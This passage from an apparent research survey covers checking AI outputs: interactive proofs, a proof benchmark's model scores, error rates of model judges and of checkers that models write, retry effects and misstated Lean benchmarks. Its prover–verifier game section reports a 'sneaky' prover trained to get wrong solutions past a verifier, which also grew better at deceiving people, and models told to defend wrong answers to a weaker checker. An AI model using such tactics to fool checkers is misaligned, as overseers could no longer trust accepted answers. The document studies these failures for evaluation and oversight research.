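The 24 graph rounds are independent. In other protocols each message depends on the verifier's previous one, and Sum-Check is the simplest example. Suppose the prover claims that g(x, y) = 1 + x + 2xy adds up to 8 over the four ways of setting x and y to 0 or 1. It first sends the polynomial left after summing over y, q(x) = 4x + 2. The verifier checks that q(0) + q(1) = 2 + 6 = 8 and draws a random x, say 5. The prover must now show that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) equals q(5) = 22. It sends g(5, y) = 6 + 10y, and the verifier checks that 6 + 16 = 22. The verifier then draws a random y, say 3, and computes g(5, 3) = 36 itself, which matches 6 + 10·3.

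A prover that claimed 9 would have to send a different polynomial at the start, such as 5x + 2, which agrees with the true one only at x = 0. Unless the verifier draws 0, the prover must then defend a new false claim, which the verifier exposes with its own calculation at the end.

The benchmark's instances have up to 400 variables, polynomials of degree at most five, and arithmetic modulo the prime 2^61 − 1. Two different polynomials of degree at most five agree on at most five points, so a false claim escapes detection in any given round with probability at most 5/(2^61 − 1). The total over 400 rounds is below 2^−50, so the verifier does not need to repeat the protocol. However, the prover must fix each polynomial before it sees the next random number, and an agent that loses the verifier's last message cannot continue.

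A third way of combining rounds appears in a protocol for showing that a circuit has many different outputs. The verifier draws 128 random sets of conditions on the output, and the prover has to meet at least 64 of them, each with an input whose output satisfies the conditions. If the circuit has as many outputs as the prover claims, each set can be met with probability at least 4/5. If it has at most a sixteenth as many, the probability is at most 1/4. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expected value, then limits the chance of a false acceptance to

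$$e^{-2\cdot 128\cdot(0.5-0.25)^2} = e^{-16}$$

or about one in nine million. An honest prover can also fail here through bad luck, with probability below 10^−10.

### The cases and the scoring rule

Merlin-Bench has 100 cases in 15 families, which Shu and colleagues sort into three tiers:

| Tier | Cases | Families | What the agent sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | Maximum flow, weighted satisfiability, set cover, closest lattice vector, graph homomorphism, Steiner tree | One certificate |
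| 2 | 40 | Graph non-isomorphism, Sum-Check, GKR, circuit image size, quantified formulas, Hamiltonian cycles | Messages in a multi-round protocol |
| 3 | 24 | Lean, Dafny, DRAT | A file for an existing checker |

A certificate in the first tier can be simple. For example, to prove that a network cannot carry more than 200 units, an agent sends a flow of 200 and a set of edges with total capacity 200 that cuts the source off from the destination. The third tier uses Dafny, a programming language with a tool that checks programs against formal contracts, and DRAT, a format for logs that record a step-by-step proof that a logical formula has no solution. Here the formula describes a circuit reaching a forbidden state within a set number of steps.

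Every family in the second tier has a proven soundness error below 2^−23. The circuit protocol comes closest to that limit. The third tier has no such bounds, and its guarantees come from the three checkers.

Each case is a generator that draws a random seed and produces a newly scrambled problem of about the same difficulty each time, so an agent cannot pass by remembering an answer.

An agent built by Shu and colleagues wrote most of the benchmark. It searched the literature for special structure that makes a hard problem tractable, then hid that structure in the instances. A case stayed in only if GPT-5.6 Sol could finish it in time when given the structure and a reference solution, and at least one weaker model failed without them. People then reviewed the cases. The scores depend on this filter, since easier cases would have raised them. The filter may also favour Sol slightly, because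 it removes cases that another model could finish but Sol could not, even with help.

The ten-minute limit begins when the verifier starts and covers reading the task, computing, uploading and the verifier's own checking. The agent gets one attempt and cannot retry after a rejection, so the chance of a false acceptance does not build up.

An agent scores only if it earns what Shu and colleagues call a strict pass. The verifier must accept the proof, a separate audit must confirm the transcript, and the agent must stay within the limits on time, resources and access. An accepted proof can therefore still score zero. The strict-pass rate cannot exceed the verifiability rate, which is averaged here over 15 verifiers.

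### Scores

Ten models took part, one of them in two harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that lets it run commands and edit files.

| Model | Harness | Tier 1 (36) | Tier 2 (40) | Tier 3 (24) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 24 | 24 | 14 | 62 |
| Claude 5 Opus | Claude Code | 24 | 18 | 17 | 59 |
| Claude 5 Sonnet | Claude Code | 21 | 13 | 19 | 53 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Codex | 20 | 9 | 9 | 38 |
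| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek Harness | 16 | 12 | 8 | 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Codex | 16 | 10 | 9 | 35 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Codex | 19 | 9 | 7 | 35 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Codex | 18 | 7 | 7 | 32 |
| GLM 5.3 | Codex | 17 | 9 | 6 | 32 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | Codex | 18 | 8 | 5 | 31 |
| Kimi K3 | Codex | 16 | 3 | 3 | 22 |

Shu and colleagues also ran two of the models three times each. Sol passed an average of 62.0 cases per run (standard deviation 2.0) and Terra passed 41.3 (standard deviation 2.9). By tier, Sol averaged 25.0, 21.0 and 16.0 passes, and Terra averaged 19.7, 9.3 and 12.3. The difference was largest in the multi-round tier, where Sol passed more than twice as many cases as Terra.

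Given this much variation between runs, the three-case difference between Sol and Opus in the table is too small to rank them. The harness also affects results. DeepSeek V4 Pro passed 12 multi-round cases in DeepSeek's own harness and 7 in OpenAI's Codex. The GPT and Claude models ran in their makers' harnesses, while GLM and Kimi ran in Codex, so a comparison between companies is partly a comparison between harnesses.

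Few people need to prove that two scrambled graphs differ, so it matters whether the first two tiers predict performance in the third, practical tier. Across the table's 11 rows, the Spearman correlation between passes in the first two tiers and passes in the third is 0.834, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Much of this correlation comes from the gap between the top three agents and the rest. The top three rank in the opposite order on the practical tier, with Sonnet first and Sol third, and the correlation among the other eight rows is about 0.65. The overall correlation is weak evidence of a separate skill at proving things, because agents that are better at programming in general would also do better on all three tiers.

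Shu and colleagues tested the link more directly. A model read records of attempts at the first two tiers and wrote a guide of about 600 words. A fresh agent then had five minutes to study the guide before each practical task. On 48 practical cases, Terra passed 36.1% with a control guide whose writer had seen no records, 43.1% with a guide from its own records, and 51.4% with one that Sol wrote. Sol went from 64.6% to 72.9%, but the standard deviations were 5.5 and 9.6 points, so the gain could be chance. On two outside benchmarks, the changes ranged from a loss of 1.3 points to a gain of 5. Terra may have done better with Sol's guide because Sol writes better guides. No run tested this by giving Terra a guide that Sol had written without records.

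### Why runs failed

An agent can fail a case even if it has some idea how to prove the claim. Shu and colleagues reviewed the 40 multi-round runs of Sol and of Terra and recorded whether the agent had found an adequate method. They also recorded practice errors, such as malformed messages, lost protocol state, invalid files and broken access or resource rules. Running out of time because of a poor method did not count as a practice error.

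| Multi-round runs (40 each) | Sol | Terra |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 24 | 9 |
| Failed with the right method | 8 | 7 |
| Failed without an adequate method | 8 | 24 |
| Made a practice error | 7 (17.5%) | 18 (45.0%) |

Practice errors occurred only in failed runs, in 44% of Sol's and 58% of Terra's. They did not necessarily cause the failures, since a run could have both a practice error and a poor method.

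Half of Sol's failures came after it had found the right method. If finding the method were enough, Sol would have scored 80% in this tier instead of 60%, and Terra 40% instead of 22.5%. The experiment on greatest common divisors showed a gap between knowing an answer and proving it. These agents also had a gap between knowing how to prove a claim and completing the proof under the protocol. Both kinds of failure matter equally to someone who needs an accepted proof, but the pass rate understates how well a model reasons, by an amount that differs from model to model.

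Sol would probably have passed more often with a longer time limit. Its successful runs averaged 269 seconds and its failed runs 532, close to the limit of 600. Terra's failed runs averaged 436 seconds, and practice errors may have cut some of them short, since a single rejected message ends the attempt.

### Changing the tools and the instructions

To measure how much the tools contribute, Shu and colleagues removed them on 18 first-tier cases. The model received the whole problem as text and had to write out its certificate directly. Sol dropped from 12 passes to 2 (55.6 percentage points) and Terra from 10 to 2 (44.4 points). Answer length may explain part of the drop, because the certificate for a flow problem must give a number for every edge, and some of these problems have more than 18,000 edges. Either way, a model's score without tools is a poor guide to its score with them. The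 six models in Ryan and colleagues' Coq study also had no tools.

By contrast, easy problems barely test an agent that has tools. Of 18 cases that well-known fast algorithms can solve, Luna and Terra each passed 17 and Sol passed all 18.

The instructions mattered nearly as much. Shu and colleagues gave Terra the 40 multi-round cases with the ordinary prompt and with three kinds of added advice:

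| Prompt | What it adds | Passed (of 40) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Nothing | 9 |
| Engineer | How to run the protocol: save every reply, check messages before sending, keep time in reserve | 14 |
| Student | A general method for the problem family | 9 |
| Expert | The Student advice, plus how this case was built and a strategy for it | 22 |

For the graph problems, the Student prompt recommends looking for a property that renaming does not change. For the prism and the ladder, the Expert prompt names such a property, namely whether two colours are enough.

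The Engineer prompt contains no mathematics, yet it added five passes, much more than the variation among Terra's three baseline runs. Practice errors remained common despite explicit instructions on how to avoid them, falling only from 18 runs to 15.

The Student result is more surprising. When Terra was given a general method, the runs without an adequate method fell from 24 to 18, but the runs that failed despite the right method rose from 7 to 13. Terra had the right method for six more problems but proved none of them, so the advice seems to have had no effect if we look only at the pass rate.

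Terra passed about as many cases with the Expert prompt as Sol did without help. The Expert prompt reveals the structure that the benchmark was designed to hide, so Terra's score of 22 is not a fair measure of what it can do alone. The score may be closer to what a specialist would get from Terra, since a specialist often knows where a problem came from. A prompt combining the Expert and Engineer advice might have done better still, but none was tested.

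The same model, with the same cases and verifiers, proved anywhere from 22.5% to 55% of the claims. Each rate applies to the model together with its harness, tools, time limit and instructions, and needs to be measured again if any of them changes.

### Only true claims

Every instance in Merlin-Bench has a true claim to prove. For example, the two graphs always differ, and the circuit always has enough outputs. In some families, such as Sum-Check, the agent computes a number itself and may claim a wrong one. The verifier then almost certainly rejects the claim, and the attempt counts as an ordinary failure.

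The score therefore measures how often an agent can prove a true claim. It doesn't measure how often the agent asserts something false, or what it would do if told to prove a false claim. Two agents could both score 62 and still respond differently when told to prove that two isomorphic graphs differ. One might report that the claim is wrong, while the other might guess 24 times. The soundness bound protects anyone who runs the verifier against the second agent, but not someone who only reads what the agent says.

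Shu and colleagues propose a two-sided version for later use. The agent would get one session to prove a claim and another to prove its opposite, and would score if the verifier accepted exactly one. Nobody would need to know the answer beforehand, so the cases could include open problems. Their example is whether the Conway 99-graph, a highly regular graph on 99 vertices, exists.

Even that version would not count false assertions, because an agent could argue both sides and still get full credit when only the true one passed. To count them, an evaluator could give the agent one session, let it choose which side to defend, and record how often it chose the wrong one.

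## When the checker is a model, a test suite or a person

Every multi-round verifier in Merlin-Bench has a soundness error below 2^−23, which is small enough to ignore. If a verifier's error is one in a hundred, how far to trust an answer it accepts depends on the model that produced the answer as well as on the verifier.

### Wrong answers among the accepted ones

For a model with correctness rate α, the probability of an answer that is both accepted and wrong is at most (1 − α)s. The earlier bound α ≥ (β − s)/(1 − s) means that 1 − α is at most (1 − β)/(1 − s). Substituting this and dividing by β, the probability of acceptance, gives

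$$\Pr[\text{wrong}\mid\text{accepted}] \;\le\; \frac{s\,(1-\beta)}{(1-s)\,\beta}$$

Suppose s = 0.01. If the verifier accepts 96% of the model's answers, at most about 0.04% of the accepted answers are wrong. If it accepts 5%, the limit is about 19%, because the model might give 960 wrong answers in 1,000, and about 10 of those could be among the 50 answers the verifier accepts. If it accepts 1% (β = 0.01), the limit is 100%, because a model that is always wrong could get that many answers accepted.

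Repeating a randomised check solves the problem with little extra work, but only if the runs err independently. Three such runs reduce s from 0.01 to one in a million, which lowers the limit for the model with β = 0.05 from 19% to 0.002%.

### Measured error rates and base rates

Nobody can derive a soundness error for a language model that reads proofs, a software test suite or a human reviewer, so evaluators run the checker on outputs that experts have already labelled. The false acceptance rate f is the share of wrong outputs the checker accepts, and the false rejection rate r is the share of right outputs it rejects. Both rates are averages over one test set.

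To find the share of accepted outputs that are right, one also needs the base rate b, the share of all outputs that are right. Accepted right outputs make up b(1 − r) of the total and accepted wrong ones (1 − b)f, so

$$\Pr[\text{right}\mid\text{accepted}] = \frac{b\,(1-r)}{b\,(1-r)+(1-b)\,f}$$

Put another way, an acceptance multiplies the odds that an output is right by (1 − r)/f.

In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) had ten language models judge 888 model-written proofs of problems from undergraduate courses and doctoral qualifying exams. Mathematicians had marked each proof valid or invalid, disregarding small slips that were easy to fix. GPT-5.5 accepted 78.9% of the valid proofs and rejected 73.3% of the invalid ones, so its acceptance roughly triples the odds that a proof is valid. If half of all proofs are valid, about 75% of those it accepts are valid, but this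 falls to about 25% if only a tenth of all proofs are valid. In that case, out of 1,000 proofs, it would accept 79 of the 100 valid ones and 240 of the 900 invalid ones.

| Judge | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs accepted | Accepted proofs that are valid, if half of all are | …if a tenth are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 78.9% | 26.7% | 75% | 25% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78.1% | 29.4% | 73% | 23% |
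| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 51.0% | 65% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 62.1% | 61% | 15% |

The last two columns follow from the formula. Claude Opus 4.8 rejects hardly any valid proofs, but it also accepts most of the invalid ones, so its acceptance is the weakest evidence of the four that a proof is valid. Newer models may judge better.

GPT-5.5 accepted 112 invalid proofs in the error analysis. It missed faulty reasoning, such as an unjustified leap, in 74 of them and a structural fault, such as an incomplete argument, in 25. It rarely made structural errors in its own proofs, so a model that can avoid a mistake may still miss it in someone else's proof. It also rejected 95 valid proofs, judging 94 of them too strictly, often by objecting to conventional omissions or harmless notation. When Kong and colleagues required its explanation to match the experts' account of what was wrong,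 its score on invalid proofs fell from 73.3% to 55.1%, so it had rejected some of them for the wrong reasons.

False acceptance also inflates pass rates. Kong and colleagues trained an automatic verifier to score the proofs that models write. On 94 held-out proofs, it accepted 79.4% of the valid ones and 15% of the invalid ones. With a false acceptance rate of 15%, a model that never wrote a valid proof would still pass about 15% of the time. The false acceptance rate was much lower for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model. That model passed on only 2.2% of its attempts at the qualifying-exam problems, so the verifier can have accepted no more than about 2% of its invalid proofs. The rate was probably higher on the labelled set because Kong and colleagues had filled it with plausible proofs that were hard to judge. A checker's false acceptance rate can evidently vary several-fold depending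 on which wrong outputs it judges.

How reliably a model checks answers also depends on the questions. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, one model, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned another, Claude Sonnet 4.6, about its answers. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Haiku accepted 101 of 151 right answers and 7 of 47 wrong ones, counting only acceptances in which Sonnet had kept its first answer. So 94% of the accepted answers were right. On questions from the harder Humanity's Last Exam, Haiku accepted 24 of 96 right answers and 134 of 417 wrong ones. Only 15% of the accepted answers were right, compared with 19% of all answers. That difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the answers Haiku accepted on those questions were more likely to be right.

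### Repeating an imperfect check

Freivalds' check improves with repetition because each run uses fresh random numbers. Repeated judgments by the same model are much less independent. The verifier that Kong and colleagues trained judges every proof eight times and accepts it only if all eight judgments are favourable. On the 94 held-out proofs, this lowered false acceptance from 23% to 15% and acceptance of valid proofs from 81.4% to 79.4%. The changes were small because the verifier mostly gave the same verdict each time, whether right or wrong. If the eight judgments had been independent, the verifier would have accepted fewer than one invalid proof in 100,000, but only 19% of the valid ones.

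Different models also make the same mistakes. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, analysed the verdicts of eight language-model judges on answers to MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six judges. One judge picked at random accepted 93.1% of right answers and 50.7% of wrong ones. A majority vote over nine such picks accepted 95.5% and 53.4%. The vote used nine times as many verdicts, but the factor by which an acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is right fell slightly, from 1.84 to 1.79.

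Voting did help on GPQA, where it cut acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised acceptance of right ones by 7%. A majority vote amplifies whichever verdict the judges usually give. It makes acceptances more reliable only if it raises acceptance of right answers by a larger factor than acceptance of wrong ones, and checking this requires labelled examples of the task.

### Checkers that models write

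Some tasks come with no checker, and a model may have to write one. For example, agents that generate their own training data need programs to filter solutions. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models 222 tasks that involved calling software tools, changing the state of an application or repairing code. (Kong and colleagues use the same name for their unrelated set of 888 proofs.) For each task, the model was given the instructions and the environment and wrote a program to accept or reject solutions. Yin and colleagues then ran the programs on 4,993 hidden solutions, including unusual but valid ones and deliberate attempts to trick a checker.

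Depending on the model, the checkers accepted between 21% and 70% of valid solutions and rejected between 79% and 96% of invalid ones. GPT-6 Astra's checkers did best overall, accepting 67.4% of valid solutions and rejecting 94.6% of invalid ones. When one of them accepts a solution, the odds that the solution is valid increase by a factor of about 12. If a tenth of all solutions were valid, 58% of the accepted ones would be valid.

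Most of the false rejections came from checkers that rejected every solution to their task. In a separate set of runs with GPT-6 Astra, about a third of the checkers did this, and they accounted for over 93% of the false rejections. Because such a checker accepts nothing, no attack succeeds against it, and it doesn't change the share of accepted solutions that are right. But an agent that used it to select training data would discard every valid solution to that task.

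In one banking task, GPT-6 Astra wrote a list of permitted operations into its checker but left out a harmless lookup that the task allowed. The checker rejected all nine valid solutions because they used that lookup. The agent had tried a solution during development, but it did not use the lookup, and the trial failed because the agent had used up its allowance of test runs. Yin and colleagues traced 16 faulty checkers in this way. For eight of them, no valid solution had passed during development, and for the other eight, the agent had tried only solutions that happened to satisfy a condition the checker wrongly imposed. One solution known to be correct would expose a checker that rejects everything, but a tester needs several different correct solutions to expose one that is too narrow.

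Checkers that came with existing benchmarks had faults as well. Yin and colleagues began with 267 tasks and dropped 45 after confirming defects in the original materials. In 35 of the dropped tasks, all from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, the scoring program counted skipped tests as passed.

### Retrying until something passes

Many benchmarks report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task is right. To reduce noise, evaluators usually generate a larger number of attempts N, count the C that are right, and calculate

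$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{N-C}{k}\Big/\binom{N}{k}$$

for each task. The fraction is the chance that k attempts drawn from the N are all wrong. With 2 right attempts in 10, pass@1 is 20% and pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or 53%.

A high pass@k means that a right answer is probably among the k attempts, but someone still has to find it. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, showed how much finding it depends on the verifier. They gave DeepSeek-Coder-V2 up to 250 attempts at each of a set of real software bugs and checked the fixes with the projects' own tests. The share of bugs with a passing fix rose from 15.9% after one attempt to 56%, compared with 43% for the best single-attempt system at the time. For mathematics problems without a checker, they selected answers by majority vote or with a reward model, which scores answers. Going from 100 to 10,000 attempts raised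 pass@k for a small Llama model from 82.9% to 98.4%, but even with the selection method that improved most, the share of problems answered correctly rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

Retrying also gives wrong answers more chances to pass. With s = 0.01 and fresh random choices each time, the upper limit on the chance that at least one of k wrong attempts passes, 1 − (1 − s)^k, rises from nearly 10% for 10 attempts to 63% for 100. A stricter verifier can offset this with little extra computation. For Freivalds' check, seven extra runs per attempt reduce the error by a factor of 128, which is more than enough to offset 100 attempts.

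No such remedy exists for a fixed flaw, because a checker that uses no randomness gives the same verdict whenever it sees the same output. If it accepts even one wrong output for some input, its soundness error on that input is 1, however low its measured false acceptance rate, because soundness error is defined by the most successful prover. Suppose a test suite passes one in 10,000 of a model's wrong programs. A user who asks for one program will probably never encounter the flaw, but a search through 100,000 programs will almost certainly find a wrong one that passes every time.

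Suppose each attempt at a task is right with probability p, and let A = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)f be the chance that the checker accepts an attempt. Iyengar shows that after N attempts, a user who picks at random among the accepted ones ends up with a right answer with probability

$$\frac{p\,(1-r)}{A}\,\Big(1-(1-A)^N\Big)$$

The first factor is the share of accepted answers that are right, with p as the base rate. More attempts bring the second factor closer to 1 but leave the first unchanged. For a single task, retrying therefore raises the chance of getting an accepted answer but doesn't make that answer more reliable.

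Across many tasks, retrying until the checker accepts an answer makes accepted answers less reliable on average. Suppose an attempt has a 90% chance of being right on half the tasks and a 1% chance on the other half, and the checker accepts all right answers and 5% of wrong ones. After one attempt per task, 94% of the accepted answers are right, since most come from easy tasks. With unlimited retries, every task ends with an accepted answer, but only 58% of those answers are right. The share of tasks with an accepted right answer rises from 46% to 58%, while the share with an accepted wrong answer rises from 3% to 42%.

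Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, observed this effect on short programming problems. They used the problems' original tests as the checker and a much larger set of tests to identify which passing programs were correct. As the number of attempts grew, more of the accepted programs were wrong. Weaker models' passing programs were also wrong more often, and some of these models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries.

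Whether another attempt is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a wrong program does four times as much harm as a right one does good, another attempt is worthwhile only if a program accepted on that attempt would be right more than 80% of the time. At that ratio, Stroebl and colleagues found that the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they plotted, even if computing was free.

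Iyengar's later analysis of programs from the same study measures the false acceptance rate, which is the share of wrong programs that pass the tests. Stroebl and colleagues reported the share of passing programs that are wrong, and the two measures can rank models differently. On one of the benchmarks, the original tests passed about 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, an early and weak model, compared with 31% of those by GPT-4o. If the weak model is right 10% of the time, the strong one is right 90% of the time, and every right program passes, then 12% of the weak model's accepted programs are wrong, compared with 3% of the strong model's. The strong model still has the lower share because it writes far fewer wrong programs, even though the tests miss more of the ones it does write. A false acceptance rate measured on today's models is therefore likely to underestimate the rate for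 the next generation.

False rejections can do more damage when there is only one attempt. Iyengar examined an agent that had one attempt at each software bug and fixed 32.5% of them. When the agent submitted only fixes that a model-based checker approved, that share fell to 25.1%, because the checker also rejected correct fixes.

### Training the verifier along with the prover

If fixed checkers fall behind the models they check, one response is to train the two together. Cem Anil and colleagues proposed this in 2021, calling it prover–verifier games. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues tried it at OpenAI in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), using a larger and a smaller model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school mathematics problems with known answers.

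Each round of training has two stages. First, the small model, the verifier, learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones, using examples from all the provers so far. Then the large model, the prover, learns to play two roles. It earns reward for convincing the verifier with right solutions in the "helpful" role and with wrong solutions in the "sneaky" role. The next round trains a new verifier on the new solutions, including the sneaky ones.

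Over the rounds of training, the verifier became harder to fool and the helpful prover became more accurate. People working under a time limit also judged the helpful solutions more accurately, although only a model had served as verifier in training. They judged the sneaky solutions less accurately, so the training had also made the sneaky prover better at deceiving people. The helpful prover solved roughly 60% of the problems, while a model trained only to get answers right solved roughly 80%. Kirchner and colleagues call this gap a legibility tax.

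*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) avoids the tax by dividing the prover's work between two models. A solver learns only to get the answer right. A translator then rewrites the solver's solution so that the verifier can check it, and loses reward if it changes the answer. A sneaky translator writes convincing solutions with wrong answers, and receives the right answer so that it can avoid giving it. With small models and school mathematics, the solver was right on 57.0% of problems, the solver and translator together on 56.9%, and a prover from an ordinary prover–verifier game on 22.3%. Kim and Lee note that the ordinary prover could not reason before writing its proof, which may explain part of the difference.

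All three figures count right answers whether or not the verifier accepts them, so they measure α, not β. On the 43% of problems that the solver gets wrong, a faithful translator writes up a wrong answer, which the verifier then has to reject. Kim and Lee did not test whether people find the translations easier to check.

Both papers prove that an ideal version of their game ends with a verifier that is complete and sound. The proofs allow the prover to be any function from problems to solutions, and Kim and Lee's also assumes that some verifier classifies every solution correctly. Trained networks meet neither condition. Hammond and Adam-Day proved that in the simplest form of the game, where the prover sends one message and the verifier decides, reaching equilibrium is neither necessary nor sufficient for having a valid proof system, even when one exists.

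Soundness is also narrower here than in an interactive proof. Kirchner and colleagues require the verifier to reject wrong solutions from provers of the same family as the helpful one, and they tested it against a limited set of attacks. When the verifier accepts a solution from a different or more capable model, that is evidence of correctness only to the extent that the model's wrong solutions resemble those the verifier learned to reject. Another round of training may fix the weaknesses that one sneaky prover found, but it doesn't limit what the next one can find.

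Tests that use deliberate deception can make a checker look more reliable than it is. Zhang and colleagues told Sonnet to defend a wrong answer to each GPQA question, and Haiku accepted 6% of these defences. When they also told Sonnet that it faced a smaller model and should keep its defence convincing, Haiku accepted 9%, though the difference could be due to chance. Haiku had accepted 15% of the wrong answers that Sonnet gave without being told to. Such mistakes tend to occur on hard questions, where Haiku is also likely to go wrong, while the deliberate wrong answers covered every question, including the easy ones.

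### People as verifiers

A person can also play the verifier, asking a model for details of its argument and checking some of them. Zhang and colleagues work out what such a review can guarantee if the person sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose a correctly performed check passes a false claim with probability at most q, and the person performs it correctly with probability at least c. The check is sure to expose a false claim only if the person does it correctly and it happens to hit the problem, which has probability at least c(1 − q). A false claim therefore passes with probability at most

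$$1 - c\,(1-q)$$

This limit assumes the worst case, in which a botched check always passes. If the person accepts a claim only after it passes n checks, the limits multiply, so a false claim is less likely to be accepted. But a true claim also has to pass every check. If the model supplies adequate information with probability at least a each time, the chance of accepting a true claim is at least (ac)^n, a lower bound that shrinks as n grows.

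The tolerance for false acceptance thus sets a minimum number of checks, and the tolerance for false rejection sets a maximum. In one of their examples, q is 0.2, the model's information is always adequate, and the person's reliability starts at 98.5% and falls by 0.1 percentage points with each check as they tire. To accept at most 10% of false claims and reject at most 20% of true ones, the person has to make between 2 and 11 checks.

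Several easy checks can be better than one thorough one. Zhang and colleagues compare two ways for a person to check a matrix product with the same total effort, aiming to accept at most 5% of false claims and at least 90% of true ones. Multiplying the matrices out is an exact check, but they assume that the person does it correctly only 93.8% of the time, so up to 6.2% of false claims could pass. With five rounds of Freivalds' check, each much easier than the full multiplication, at most 3.3% of false claims and at least 91.1% of true ones pass. The result depends on the assumed difficulty of the multiplication. If they halve its mental load, the single exact check also meets both targets, accepting at most 3.4% of false claims and at least 96.6% of true ones.

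Other claims do not divide so well. Suppose a model claims that a conference schedule meets all of 100 requirements, and a person checks randomly drawn requirements, each with 90% reliability. If only one requirement fails, each check has a 0.9% chance of exposing it, and it takes more than 300 passed checks to bring the chance of false acceptance below 5%. By then the guaranteed chance of accepting a valid schedule is practically zero. Checking the whole list twice would take only 200 checks and bring the chance of false acceptance down to 1%, but the guaranteed chance of accepting a valid schedule would still be negligible.

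These values of a and c are assumptions, and no experiment has measured them for human reviewers. Measuring an average success rate would not be enough, because c has to hold at every point in the review and against every prover. A model could give only accurate information and still lower c by presenting it in a way that makes the reviewer more likely to err.

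## Theorem-proving benchmarks whose formal problems were misstated

In a theorem-proving benchmark, a model receives a theorem in Lean, a proof assistant whose kernel accepts or rejects the model's proof. The theorem is a translation of a problem in ordinary mathematical language, and the translation may be unfaithful. People often treat these benchmarks as self-marking because a kernel without bugs accepts no wrong proofs, whereas model judges, test suites and human reviewers all accept some wrong outputs.

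*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) audited the translations in five widely used Lean benchmarks: miniF2F (488 olympiad-level problems), ProofNet (371 undergraduate textbook exercises), FormalMath (5,560 problems from olympiad to undergraduate level), CombiBench (100 combinatorics problems) and ProverBench (325 problems, mostly from textbooks and tutorials). Some have several competing versions, and the audit covered 13 versions in all.

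### One problem from text to score

One problem in the audit concerns a quantity P = t² − 12t + 180, where t is a day from 1 to 6, and asks on which day P equals 160. The answer is day 2, since 4 − 24 + 180 = 160. Such a problem goes through five steps before it contributes to a score:

1. Someone writes the problem in ordinary language or takes it from a textbook.
2. A person or a model translates it into Lean. Here the translation states that for every natural number t from 1 to 6, P = 160 if and only if t = 2.
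3. A model writes a proof of the Lean statement.
4. The kernel checks the proof.
5. Scoring software counts the accepted proofs and reports a pass rate.

The kernel certifies only step 4, that the proof establishes the formal statement. In the example, the error is in step 2. The translation makes t a natural number, so Lean's subtraction stops at zero (2 − 3 is 0). On each of the six days, t² is smaller than 12t, so t² − 12t is 0 and P is 180. The formal statement implies that P is 160 on day 2, which is now false, so no proof exists. Every model fails this problem, and the score counts each failure as if the model lacked the skill.

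Step 1 can also introduce errors. A ProverBench problem gives a general solution of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy in terms of u = y − 2x. Substituting u turns the equation into u² − 3x² = 1, and the correct formula is u + x√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ, but the source swaps x and u in this formula. The translation also left out the definition of u, so correcting the formula alone would not have fixed the problem.

At step 5, scoring software may accept a file as a proof even though the model assumed what it had to prove or the kernel never fully checked the file. Stricter scoring tools can reject such files, but they cannot correct a misstated problem.

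### How a translation changes a problem

Lean's subtraction can also reverse an answer. A FormalMath problem compares the set M of numbers a² + 1 with the set N of numbers b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive integers. Since b² − 4b + 5 = (b − 2)² + 1, N contains 1, 2, 5, 10 and so on. M contains the same numbers except 1, so M is a proper subset of N. With Lean's natural numbers, b = 1, 2 and 3 all give 5, so N no longer contains 1 or 2. N is then a proper subset of M, and the formal statement that M is a proper subset of N is false.

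Division can cause similar errors. The smallest integer n for which 1/2 < n/9 is 5. But Lean discards the remainder when it divides natural numbers, so 1/2 is 0, and n/9 is 0 until n reaches 9. A Lean statement that uses this division and gives the answer as 5 is therefore false.

An early CombiBench problem was false as formalized because its Lean statement omitted a hypothesis. In the original problem, from the 1991 Asian Pacific Mathematics Olympiad, contestants had to show that if 997 points lie in a plane and the midpoint of every pair is red, there are at least 1,991 red points. The Lean version did not require the points to be distinct. If all 997 coincide, they have a single midpoint, so the formal claim is false. The Lean version also paired each point with itself, which made the original points red as well. With distinct points, this would have guaranteed 1,993 red points, two more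 than necessary, and made the problem slightly easier. A later version corrects both errors.

A theorem with fewer hypotheses claims more, so omitting one makes the theorem harder to prove or false. Ammanamanchi and colleagues, however, class missing hypotheses as specification errors and write that such errors typically make a problem easier. That is true when a condition is missing from the conclusion, as in the Lean version of a textbook exercise on groups with 312 elements. In the textbook, the reader has to show that for some prime p dividing 312, the group has a normal Sylow p-subgroup, meaning one whose size is the largest power of p that divides 312. The Lean version omits the conditions on p, so a prover can choose p = 1 and the subgroup that contains only the identity.

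Some omissions do no harm, including the audit's main example. An exercise from Sheldon Axler's linear algebra textbook concerns a linear map T on a finite-dimensional space V. It asks for a subspace U that T maps onto T's whole range and that shares only the zero vector with T's null space. ProofNet's statement leaves out "finite-dimensional", which makes it more general than the exercise. The theorem holds in every dimension, although Ammanamanchi and colleagues write that it needs the missing condition. Given the axiom of choice, which is one of Lean's standard axioms, every subspace of a vector space has a complement, and a complement of the null space serves as U.

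Translators sometimes drop part of the question. Problem 6 of the 1983 International Mathematical Olympiad asks contestants to prove that the sides of any triangle satisfy

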